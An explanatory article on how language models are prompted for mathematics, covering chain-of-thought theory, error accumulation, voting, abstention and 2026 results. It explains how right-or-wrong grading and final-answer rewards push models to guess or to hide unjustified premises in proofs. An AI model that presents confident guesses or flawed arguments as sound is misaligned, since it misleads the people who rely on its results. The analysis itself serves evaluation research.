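# Using language models for mathematics: prompting, interpretability and error rates

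## How a language model is used on a mathematical problem

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict how text continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. A person types a mathematical problem in ordinary words and formulas, and the model returns text, which may be a number, a proof, a program or a list of papers. Terence Tao of UCLA told Quanta Magazine, in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, that these tools became useful for many different tasks in 2025. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, credits many of the advances to general-purpose models with no special mathematical training.

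### From prompt to text

Software first cuts the text into tokens, short strings from a fixed vocabulary (a common word, a fragment of a rarer one, a digit or two, a symbol). Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary of coming next. The software draws one, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer sequence. A ten-page proof takes thousands of rounds of this loop. In symbols, the probability that a model with prompt q writes the tokens t₁, …, tₙ is

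P(t₁ … tₙ | q) = P(t₁ | q) × P(t₂ | q, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | q, t₁ … tₙ₋₁).

The probability of each token depends on all the text before it, including the model's own earlier lines, but the basic generation loop doesn't check whether those lines are true. If the model writes a false lemma, the lemma becomes part of the text it continues from. The model can write that an earlier step was wrong and start over, but the basic loop never deletes anything. Because the software normally picks tokens at random from the model's probabilities, the same prompt can lead to a correct proof on one run and an incorrect one on the next.

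The prompt, q in the formula, is the text given to the model. It contains the problem, any context, and instructions on how to work and what to return. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) include an example in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, for which they ran OpenAI's models on 200 conjectures drawn at random from recent mathematics preprints. Their first prompt contained the conjecture and the whole paper it came from. In it, they told the model to give its verdict on the first line (proof, counterexample or unresolved) and to cite every outside result precisely. They also ranked an honest "unresolved" far above a claimed proof with a gap. When the verdict was "unresolved", they gave the failed attempt to a stronger model with a new prompt, which described the attempt as untrusted notes to verify before use.

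Often a person carries results from one prompt to the next by hand. Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, told Quanta Magazine how he used ChatGPT to work on a 1983 question about whether a fast optimization method due to Yurii Nesterov always converges. ChatGPT kept producing incorrect proofs that contained correct and potentially useful partial results. Ryu checked each attempt, kept the sound parts and fed them back in a new prompt. After about twelve hours of work over three days, he had a proof of a simplified version, and the full result took a few more days. A harness is software that automates such a routine by calling a model many times to draft, check, revise and select solutions.

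Before late 2024, chatbots asked for a number would often print it within a token or two, which left no room for working. Asking for the intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, helped. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. Developers usually train these reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a problem whose answer the developers already have, a program compares the final answers, and the procedure adjusts the network's weights to make attempts like the successful ones more probable. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard school competition, models without this training usually solved under 30% of the problems, and the early reasoning models solved 50 to 80%. The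 extra text made the reasoning models at least ten times as expensive to run on that exam.

In this basic scheme, the reward depends only on the final answer, so a flawed derivation that reaches the right number gets the same reward as a sound one. Developers can also reward individual steps, but then a person or an automated system has to judge them.

### What mathematicians ask for

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) divides mathematical research into discovering patterns, proving theorems and constructing counterexamples. Users' requests are more varied than that, and sorting them by how hard the output is to check helps when discussing error rates. Pixton (2025), a mathematician at the University of Michigan, says the main general principle is that models are much more useful where the user can easily verify their output.

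Code is fairly easy to check. Pixton uses models to write short Python programs that work out examples, and a user can test these fairly quickly on cases with known results. Literature search is also easy to check, because the user can open the paper. Igor Pak of UCLA told Quanta Magazine that ChatGPT finds references and connections that Google Scholar can't, and *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof* (2025) describes literature search as an almost ideal use. Computed answers, such as the value of an integral or the number of ways to tile a board, can be harder to check, because a second method or a numerical check is not always available.

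A proof or a counterexample can settle a conjecture. A proof has to cover every case, while a counterexample is a single object for which the claim fails. The search for a counterexample allows repeated guessing, according to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*. In 2026, a counterexample found with AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about polynomial maps. The hard part was finding it among so many possibilities; Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* describes checking it as quick and straightforward.

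A counterexample that is easy to check can still refute a conjecture only as written, not as intended. The counterexamples that Jenne and colleagues collected included the trivial group and a graph with a single vertex, degenerate cases that whoever posed the conjecture very likely meant to exclude.

A written proof takes the most work to check because a reader has to follow every line, and models can help with this too. While preparing lecture notes, Ryu found that a model sometimes pointed out errors in the reasoning, occasionally major ones. In November 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) recorded a larger case, in which the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof written by a human, and readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Someone still has to check each reported problem, since the report may be wrong.

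Pixton (2026), in *Large Language Models in Math*, expects the usefulness of language models to vary greatly with the person and the type of problem.

### A right answer and a valid proof

Suppose the problem is to find how many positive whole numbers divide 12, and a model returns this argument:

> 12 = 3 × 4. The number of divisors of a product equals the product of the numbers of divisors. Since 3 has two divisors and 4 has three, 12 has 2 × 3 = 6.

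The answer of six is correct, because the divisors of 12 are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12. But the argument is wrong, because the rule in its second sentence is not true in general. Applied to 12 = 2 × 6, the rule gives 2 × 4 = 8 divisors. It holds only when the two factors have no common divisor greater than 1, as with 3 and 4.

This response gets full marks on a final-answer test, which grades only the number, but fails a proof test, which grades the whole written argument. The false rule is also an unjustified premise, a non-trivial claim that a proof depends on and states as known, without proof or citation. In research, the same fault can appear as a genuine theorem quoted without one of its conditions, and it is much harder to spot 40 pages into a paper than in three sentences about the number 12.

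For an open conjecture, nearly all the value of a model's answer lies in the argument, because a coin toss would choose correctly between "true" and "false" half the time. Prompts for proof writing try to convey this. The prompt in *Discover and Prove* (2026) defines a correct answer reached by flawed reasoning as a failure, and asks for rigorous partial results where the model has no complete solution. The output may not follow these instructions, and a reader can't rely on the usual signs of competence to check. Johannes Schmitt of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich told Quanta Magazine that virtually nobody with mathematical training would make so many basic errors while also producing subtle, original and correct ideas. A clever idea in the hard part of a human's proof is some evidence that the routine part is fine, and this evidence is much weaker when a model wrote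 the proof.

### Solve rate, precision and abstention

A system's error rate depends on the denominator. The table shows the results of two invented systems on the same ten problems. A dash means the system abstained, submitting no solution instead of guessing.

| Problem | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | wrong |
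| System B | right | – | – | right | right | – | right | – | wrong | – |

Solve rate is the number of correct solutions divided by the number of problems posed. System A solved six of ten problems, for a solve rate of 60%, and System B solved four of ten, for 40%. Precision is the number of correct solutions divided by the number submitted. A submitted solutions to all ten problems, so its precision is also 60%. B submitted five and got four right, so its precision is 80%. Solve rate equals precision multiplied by the share of problems for which the system submitted a solution, which for B is 80% × 50% = 40%.

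Which system is better depends on how long it takes to check a solution. If a program can test each one in a second, A is better, because it solves two more problems and its four wrong solutions take only seconds to reject. If each solution is a 60-page proof that an expert must referee, B is better, because only one of its five proofs is wrong, while four of A's ten are wrong and nothing distinguishes them from the correct ones. Precision and solve rate should be reported together, because either is easy to inflate alone. A system that submits a solution only to the easiest problem on the list can reach a precision of 100% with a solve rate of 10%.

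*Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) reports eight independent runs on one conjecture. Seven gave correct proofs, and the eighth gave an incomplete argument that the model did not present as finished. Counted by run rather than by problem, the solve rate is 87.5% and the precision is 100%.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that on October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 posed to the model. That is a solve rate of about 9%, or about 6% counting only the 63% of the 372 that OpenAI presents as fully solved. An earlier OpenAI announcement had a rate of 45%, so a solve rate probably reflects the choice of problems as much as the system. Most announcements omit the number of problems attempted. Speaking to Quanta Magazine, Tao described scattered successes in "a big sea of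 unreported failures".

Scoring rules affect how often a model abstains. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess can never score worse than "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) finds this right-or-wrong grading in many influential tests and argues that it rewards guessing. Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses k points. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − k(1 − p) on average, which beats abstaining only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With k = 3, the threshold is 75%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) studied rewarding "I don't know" during training. On mathematics problems, moderate rewards reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy, and larger models handled this trade-off better.

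The prompt can also push the model in either direction. Under one prompt in *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), the model may not conclude that a problem is open and must guess if necessary. The prompt's stated goal is a confident, complete, wrong attempt. An error rate measured with that prompt would be a poor guide to the same model's error rate with the prompt that Jenne and colleagues used.

### Lean, and the position in December 2026

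Lean is a programming language in which people and models write theorems and proofs so that a computer can check every logical step. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that a small trusted program, the kernel, has to accept each proof. An accepted proof proves the statement as written in Lean, which may not match the theorem in the paper.

By December 2026 models had resolved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reported that in September OpenAI announced a solution, written out in Lean, to the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open question about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann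 Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes the repeated, expert-guided work with Claude that produced the proof, whereas almost all of OpenAI's October results came from a simple prompt. Errors remain common. Only 42% of the 372 October results came with a complete Lean proof, and Leech and colleagues counted three proofs that OpenAI had withdrawn and 14 others it had repaired within four days, though they regard repairs as normal at the frontier. On the 200 random conjectures, Jenne and colleagues obtained 125 proposed resolutions, about one in six of which failed a review. A fresh instance of the model that had written the solution did the reviewing, so any mistake common to both would have passed.

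## What theory says about written steps and accumulating errors

A chain of thought lets a language model compute things it otherwise couldn't, but it also adds steps where the model can make mistakes. Complexity theory explains the extra computing power fairly precisely. The theory of how errors accumulate is mostly elementary probability, and the best-known formula describes current models poorly.

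### Why written steps add computing power

Most language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of similar layers. In each layer, attention heads fetch information from earlier positions in the text, and a small network then processes each position separately. A layer works on all positions at once, so a longer problem gets more parallel computation but passes through the same number of layers. A model with 80 layers does 80 rounds of computation before producing its next token, whether the problem has ten symbols or ten thousand.

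Suppose five cups stand in a row and a problem lists n shuffles of them. The obvious method is to apply the shuffles one after another. A transformer that must give the final arrangement immediately has a fixed number of rounds of computation, however large n is. If it is allowed to write out steps, it can record the arrangement after each shuffle, and each new line follows easily from the previous one.

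Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on this task in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate for guessing among five options. Models that wrote the intermediate arrangements solved the task. Control models were trained with the same arrangements as targets but couldn't write them down and read them back, and they didn't solve the task well either. So the gain probably comes from the extra computation and not just from richer training data.

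Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates, make this idea exact. A circuit's depth is the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems solvable by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size whose gates may also take a majority vote over any number of inputs. Polynomial size means that the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length n. A transformer that answers without writing intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC⁰, if its internal numbers have about log n bits each. The class NC¹ allows depth proportional to log n, with two inputs per gate, and the cup problem is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve the cup problem at every length without writing intermediate steps.

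The same limit applies to school mathematics. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied two tasks, evaluating an arithmetic expression and solving a system of linear equations, both modulo a prime to keep the set of numbers finite. They proved that, assuming TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a fixed-depth model of polynomial size cannot solve either task if it answers at once. They then constructed transformers that solve both tasks by writing out the working, with five layers for arithmetic, four for equations, and a width that doesn't grow with the problem. Writing the whole solution takes a smaller network than writing only the answer because every token goes back in as input, so the effective depth grows with the length of the text.

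*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer's expressive power depends on the number of steps it writes.

| Written steps, for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems solvable with memory proportional to log n (the class L) |
| About n | Anything a machine with finitely many states can, including the cup problem |
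| Polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

For the last two rows, Merrill and Sabharwal built transformers that simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, at one token per machine step. Li and colleagues built transformers that simulate a circuit. To produce each token, attention looks up the values of a gate's two inputs, the feed-forward network computes the gate's output, and the model writes that output for later gates to use. A circuit with T gates takes about T tokens. Very short chains add little because log n binary tokens can form only n different sequences, and a shallow circuit can try all of them in parallel.

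The written text has to carry results from one step to the next. In an earlier experiment by Wei and colleagues, a model that wrote only dots before answering did no better than one that answered directly, as Li and colleagues' theory predicts.

These theorems concern which weights exist, and training may not find those weights. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions also idealize attention and slightly alter the usual architecture, and Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length. A polynomial number of steps can still be enormous, and Merrill and Sabharwal think that running a large transformer for that many steps is probably impractical. Simulating an algorithm is also only part of mathematics, since nobody has the algorithm for an open problem.

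### The complexity assumptions after the 2026 results

Nobody has proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, but assuming they do is enough to separate models that write nothing from models that write at length, because the other classes in the table contain NC¹. The claim that log n steps can't solve the hardest problems in P also assumes that P is larger than L. Li and colleagues have another result that doesn't depend on an unproven assumption. If a model's internal numbers have a constant number of bits, which is closer to real hardware, it can tell whether a long string contains an odd or an even number of ones when it writes out steps, but not when it answers at once.

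Several of the year's results were close enough to this subject to need checking. In October OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) lists hardness results that had relied on it, such as limits on finding cliques in graphs. The transformer theorems never used the hypothesis, and a somewhat faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not affect the power of constant-depth circuits. The October release also included a proof that randomness adds nothing to computation with logarithmic memory. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, includes that proof but no result that settles whether TC⁰ equals NC¹.

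In November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP about circuits that add and multiply. But as Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) points out, it is still unknown whether an ordinary program can count the solutions of an NP problem in polynomial time. So the separations still depend, as they did in 2023, on an unproved assumption that no 2026 result appears to have affected.

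The assumption that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ perhaps deserves slightly less trust than before. Feng and colleagues described TC⁰ = NC¹ as widely regarded as impossible, but many researchers had also believed the exponential time hypothesis, which has since been refuted. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts lowering his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raising it to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP result. A reduction of about that size seems right here. The results of the experiments with small transformers would still hold if the assumption were false, but they would need another explanation.

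P versus NP was still open on December 3, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols in a standard formal system is NP-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems in NP. Models that write polynomially many steps can solve exactly the problems in P. So if P ≠ NP, no model can find every short proof with a chain of polynomial length, though one might still find the proof of any particular theorem.

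### Errors over a long argument

In the simplest theory of errors, an argument has n steps, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole argument is right only if every step is, so the probability that it is right is pⁿ. With 100 steps, this is about 0.37 for p = 0.99 and about 0.90 for p = 0.999. With 1,000 steps, these probabilities fall to about 0.00004 and 0.37. For an even chance of getting all 1,000 steps right, p must be about 0.9993.

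Dziri and colleagues popularized an argument of this kind in *Faith and Fate* (2023). They represented problems such as multi-digit multiplication as graphs of elementary steps, and argued that errors compound as the graph grows. Merrill and Sabharwal note that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, did worse the deeper the graph was. This was a reasonable account of a model that wrote its steps once and seldom went back, but it would have been a bad forecast for the reasoning models that arrived the following year. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding the network of least total weight that connects a set of points, a problem open for decades. Aaronson quotes their statement that GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas entirely, and that they then verified and simplified the work.

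Successes like that don't measure p, because people and programs select them from many attempts. The small models that Feng and colleagues trained are better evidence. With only three layers, they solved systems of five equations almost perfectly, writing chains of roughly 500 tokens. If token errors were independent, getting 99% of such chains fully correct would require an error rate of about one token in 50,000. On a routine task that a model has learned well, errors can be so rare that compounding hardly matters at that length. This may not hold for steps that require a new idea.

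So p isn't a constant of the model, and it is well defined only once someone decides what counts as a step, since one line of a proof may contain ten inferences.

Assuming that errors are independent is even worse. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on 90% of problems, and on the other 10% it gets each step right with probability 0.9. Its average accuracy per step is 0.99, the same as in the first calculation. But over 100 steps it gets 90% of the arguments right, rather than the 37% calculated by assuming independence, because the mistakes are concentrated in a few arguments. Estimating the accuracy of an n-step argument by raising the average accuracy per step to the power n can be wrong by this much.

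Correcting errors also improves the chance of a sound result. If each step goes wrong with probability e, and the model finds and fixes a fraction r of its errors before anything depends on them, the chance that no error survives n steps is (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ. With e = 0.01 and r = 0.9, the chance for 100 steps rises from 0.37 to 0.90, though the corrections require extra text. Errors in an approach that the model abandons need no correction. The weak point of this estimate is r, which is presumably high for a slip in arithmetic and low for a plausible false lemma, where the model would have to reject something it has just written as fact.

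### What voting can and can't fix

Another remedy is to run the same prompt several times and take the most common answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each of five independent samples is right with probability 0.6. The majority is right when three, four or five samples are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683.

Five votes therefore raise accuracy from 60% to about 68%. With 25 votes it is about 85%, and it approaches 100% as the number of votes grows. The Marquis de Condorcet made this argument about juries in 1785. But if each sample is right only 40% of the time, five votes lower accuracy to about 32%.

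Voting over many samples selects the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is right. When the answer is a number, the right one can therefore win even if the model gives it less than half the time. For example, if 30% of samples give the right number and no wrong number gets more than 10%, the right number wins given enough samples.

But 0.6 is usually an average over questions of different difficulty. Suppose each sample is right with probability 0.8 on half the questions and 0.4 on the rest, perhaps because a common misconception makes errors more likely there. A single sample scores 60% on average. Five votes score 94% on the easier half and 32% on the harder half, for an average of 63%. With 25 votes the average falls to about 58%, and with unlimited votes it falls to 50%, which is worse than using a single sample. If the samples for each question are either all right or all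 wrong, voting doesn't change the score.

Even if the software draws every sample independently, the samples come from the same model and prompt, so they can share the same misconceptions. Experiments have found that voting improves results on final-answer tests, which suggests that wrong answers there often differ from one another. Proofs are harder to vote on because two correct proofs of a theorem may not have a sentence in common. Voting only on the verdict, "true" or "false", doesn't show whether any of the arguments is valid.

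Agreement also helps the system decide when to abstain. If it submits an answer on the mixed test above only when all five samples agree, it answers about 21% of the questions, and 81% of those answers are correct. Its solve rate drops from 63% to 17%.

### The incentive to guess

The marking scheme determines which of those two policies scores better. If a wrong answer loses no points, submitting every majority answer earns 0.63 points per question and waiting for unanimity earns 0.17. If a wrong answer loses three points, always submitting earns about −0.48 and waiting earns about +0.05. A developer who tunes a system on a test with no penalty for wrong answers will unintentionally end up with a system that guesses.

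This is the incentive that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes in the field's tests. A penalty of k points for a wrong answer puts the threshold for guessing at k/(1 + k). If an abstention also earns a points, a model whose answer is right with probability p should submit it only if

p > (a + k)/(1 + k).

A test can therefore raise the confidence threshold for answering by penalizing errors, as the expert-graded test First Proof does with negative scores, or by giving partial credit for honest abstention. If "I don't know" earns a quarter of a point and errors carry no penalty, the threshold is 25%.

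The paper attributes errors to training as well as scoring. It argues that the usual training objectives would lead to errors even if every training document were correct, because producing valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid from invalid ones. For example, a model can't infer the title of someone's dissertation from patterns in other titles. When the researchers asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, none got the title or the year right. The analysis doesn't depend on the transformer architecture and covers reasoning models too.

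There are two good objections to applying this to mathematics. The threshold helps only a model that can estimate p. If a wrong answer loses three points, a model that estimates p at 90% expects to gain 0.6 points by answering, but if it is right only half the time, it loses one point on average. Better marking would give developers a reason to train models to estimate p accurately, but wouldn't by itself make the estimates accurate. Guessing is also sometimes the right policy. When a program can test each candidate counterexample in a second, a penalty for wrong candidates would discourage the search that the user wants.

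Proofs raise a further difficulty because the guess is often a step inside the argument. A model that inserts an unjustified premise instead of abstaining is penalized only if the grader finds the gap. If a correct proof earns one point, a detected faulty proof loses three, and abstaining scores zero, a model should submit only when its proof has more than a 75% chance of being correct, provided graders catch every fault. If graders miss half of the faulty proofs, the expected score for a faulty proof rises from −3 to −1, and the threshold falls to 50%.

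An earlier theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala defines a fact as anything that the distribution of training documents could contain, and a hallucination as everything else. *Innovation* (2026) notes that this leaves no semantic notion of truth. The definition would count a false lemma in a published paper as a fact, and a correct proof as a hallucination if no document in the distribution could contain the theorem it proves.

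## Experiments on how to prompt for mathematics

The best-known prompting methods date from 2022, when a language model usually wrote out its reasoning only if the prompt led it to. Researchers compared these methods mostly on GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic and are graded on the final answer. A good prompt could triple a model's score. Reasoning models write out their steps without being prompted to, so most of that advantage has gone. A prompt still has to state the problem properly and make clear which outcomes are acceptable, but there is much less experimental evidence about this.

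A problem from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) can illustrate all the methods. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have now?

### Worked examples and written steps

Few-shot prompting puts a few solved problems before the new one, and the model tends to answer in the same form as the examples. One of Wei and colleagues' examples concerns a man with 5 tennis balls who buys two cans of 3. If the example gives only the answer, 11, the model also answers a problem about a cafeteria with just a number, which is 27 in their illustration. Adding more examples of this kind doesn't help much. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022), a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 10.4% on GSM8K with no examples and 15.6% with either two or eight.

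In chain-of-thought prompting, each example includes a short solution before its answer. One solution says that a man starts with 5 balls, that two cans of 3 make 6 more, and that 5 + 6 = 11. Given a new problem, the model then writes its own steps, such as 23 − 20 = 3 apples remaining after lunch and 3 + 6 = 9, before answering 9. With eight such examples, Wei and colleagues raised the GSM8K score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9%, and that of GPT-3 from 15.6% to 46.9%. Small models did worse with these prompts, and the researchers found that they tended to write fluent but illogical steps. A GPT-3 version with 6.7 billion parameters fell from 4.0% to 2.4%.

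The order of the reasoning and the answer matters, as the theory of written steps would predict. LaMDA, another Google model, scored 14.3% when the examples gave the reasoning first. When they gave the answer first, it scored 6.1%, about the same as with no reasoning at all (6.5%). Examples that gave only an equation before the answer didn't help either (5.4%), probably because translating a whole GSM8K problem into one equation is the hard part.

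Wei and colleagues also read 50 of LaMDA's solutions that had reached the right answer, and found the reasoning sound in all but one or two. These were free-response problems, where a lucky guess rarely produces the right number. The researchers saw many more right answers with bad reasoning on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions.

Kojima and colleagues then showed that the worked examples were largely unnecessary. They put the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the problem, and the model wrote out its reasoning. A second prompt repeated the problem and the reasoning and added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completed with a number. For the cafeteria problem, the model would write the same two sums as before, without the tennis ball example in its prompt. This method raised the GPT-3 version's accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%,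 compared with 48.7% with eight worked examples. So most of the ability was already in the model, and the examples mainly got it to write down the steps.

### Voting, subproblems and programs

Self-consistency means sampling many chains of thought for the same problem and choosing the most common final answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 solutions per problem. Take the cafeteria problem, which starts with 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. Suppose that 31 solutions give 9, five stop after lunch and give 3, and four add all the numbers and give 49. The chosen answer is then 9. On GSM8K, voting raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%.

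Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each solution's vote by the probability the model assigned to it. With probabilities adjusted for length, this scored 74.1%, no better than a plain vote, because the model assigned nearly the same probability to right and wrong solutions. Voting requires generating 40 times as much text as a single attempt.

Another approach is to have the model split the problem up. In Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the model first lists easier subproblems, then solves them in order through separate prompts, each containing the answers so far. The cafeteria problem becomes "How many apples are left after lunch?" and then, with the answer 3 in the prompt, the original question. The method is meant for problems longer than the examples in the prompt. In one test, the model had to join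 the last letters of a list of words, with examples of only two and three words. On lists of twelve words, accuracy was 31.8% with ordinary chain of thought and 74.0% with the subproblem method. Most of the remaining errors were slips such as dropping or doubling a letter while copying the previous result.

In November 2022 two groups proposed having the model write a program and letting an interpreter run it. For the cafeteria, a suitable program is:

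```
apples_at_start = 23
apples_used = 20
apples_bought = 6
answer = apples_at_start - apples_used + apples_bought
```

If a model writes a Python program to solve a problem, it has to understand the problem, but Python does the arithmetic. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, and raised its GSM8K score from 65.6% with chain of thought to 72.0%. When the researchers replaced one number in each problem with a random integer of up to seven digits, the chain-of-thought score fell to 23.1%, while programs still scored 61.2%. In 16 of the 25 problems they compared, the model's wording was almost identical with small and large numbers, so the main fault was in the arithmetic, not the plan.

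Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, got a similar gain with Codex, from 63.1% to 71.6%. Using a calculator to correct the sums in an ordinary chain of thought gave only 65.4%. The researchers blame the software that searched the text for sums, which missed many of them. A program can also express calculations that a model does badly in prose, such as repeating a step 50 times or solving a cubic equation.

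Several of these experiments used the same version of Codex, so its GSM8K scores give the fairest comparison. The figures with voting come from Wang et al. and Gao et al.

| What the prompt and software did | Codex on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Examples with answers only | 19.7% |
| Examples with chain of thought | 60.1 to 65.6% |
| Chain of thought, vote over 40 samples | 78.0% |
| Examples with programs | 72.0% |
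| Programs, vote over 40 samples | 80.4% |

Writing the steps down accounts for most of the improvement. Voting and programs each help a good deal further, but using both helps only slightly more than voting alone, presumably because they correct many of the same mistakes.

### Sensitivity to wording and format

The second row of the table is a range because Wang and colleagues reported 60.1%, Wei and colleagues 63.1% and Gao and colleagues 65.6%, although all three groups used the same eight examples and always took the most probable token. A gain of two or three points for a new prompting method may therefore come from the set-up, particularly if the baseline comes from someone else's paper.

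Deliberate changes had much larger effects. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 alternatives to "Let's think step by step" on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems. The model scored 17.7% without any such phrase.

| Phrase after the problem | Score on MultiArith |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7% |
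| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3% |

The single word "First" did almost as well as the famous sentence, so that sentence's exact wording isn't essential. All nine phrases that invited reasoning scored at least 45.7%, while the seven others scored at most 18.8%. But scores among the nine still varied by 33 points, a difference that would be hard to predict from reading the phrases.

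The choice of examples also affects accuracy. When different people wrote the worked solutions for the same eight problems, LaMDA's GSM8K score ranged from 14.3% to 17.6%. A deliberately terse version scored 11.1%, and examples without reasoning scored 6.5%. Kojima and colleagues gave their model worked examples from a multiple-choice test of common sense. It scored 31.9% on a multiple-choice algebra test, not far below the 39.0% it scored with algebra examples. On MultiArith, where the answer is a number, it scored 27.0% instead of 88.2%. Scores seem to depend largely on the format of the examples, and less on their subject.

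Some of the sensitivity to prompt wording has nothing to do with reasoning. On a task about whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it, the same model scored 12.8% with one phrase for extracting the answer and 53.8% with another. Guessing would get about half of these questions right, so the lower score probably means that the grading program couldn't find a yes or no in the output. Anyone comparing prompts should check for this before concluding that one improves a model's reasoning.

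All of these numbers describe models from 2022. A model trained to reason doesn't need a phrase that triggers reasoning, so the biggest differences in the table of phrases should mostly disappear with such models. The old numbers can't be used to predict how much rewording a research problem changes a 2026 model's score.

### Why the gains shrank

The 2022 prompting methods made models work through problems step by step, which they could already do but usually didn't. Reinforcement learning has since made this the default, because attempts that work through the steps reach the right answer more often. Models trained this way usually don't need "think step by step" in the prompt.

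Chain of thought remains valuable in mathematics, but telling a model to use it no longer is. In *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), Sprague and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers, tested 14 models on 20 datasets, and found large benefits from chain of thought mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, answering at once was almost as accurate as reasoning first, except where the question or the response contained an equals sign. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), Meincke and colleagues tested the instruction on graduate-level science questions. It gave reasoning models little or no extra accuracy and made their responses take 20 to 80% longer. Science questions aren't proofs, but there is no obvious reason the instruction would do more for a model that already writes pages of working on a mathematical problem.

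In *Advancing Mathematics Research with Generative AI*, Carbone (2025), a mathematician at Rutgers University, also advises from experience that reasoning models need less explicit chain-of-thought prompting and that simpler prompts with a clearly defined goal may work better.

Better models also left less room for improvement on the old tests. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 scored 92.0% on GSM8K with chain of thought and 97.2% with programs. This gain of about five points was smaller than those of 2022, but it removed about two thirds of the remaining errors. Programs therefore remained useful, and chat systems now often run code.

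### What a present-day prompt contains

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions are not yet public. OpenAI supplied a prompt for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro for the project's second round, and Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) printed it in *First Proof Second Batch*. The prompt is only a few sentences long and was the same for all ten problems. It follows the question and asks for a complete and rigorous proof, organized into lemmas and theorems, with a proof or careful citation for every intermediate statement. The output must be a LaTeX document that compiles. The prompt contains no worked examples, hints or instruction to think step by step, but it does tell the model to work very hard and not to return "until a complete proof is achieved".

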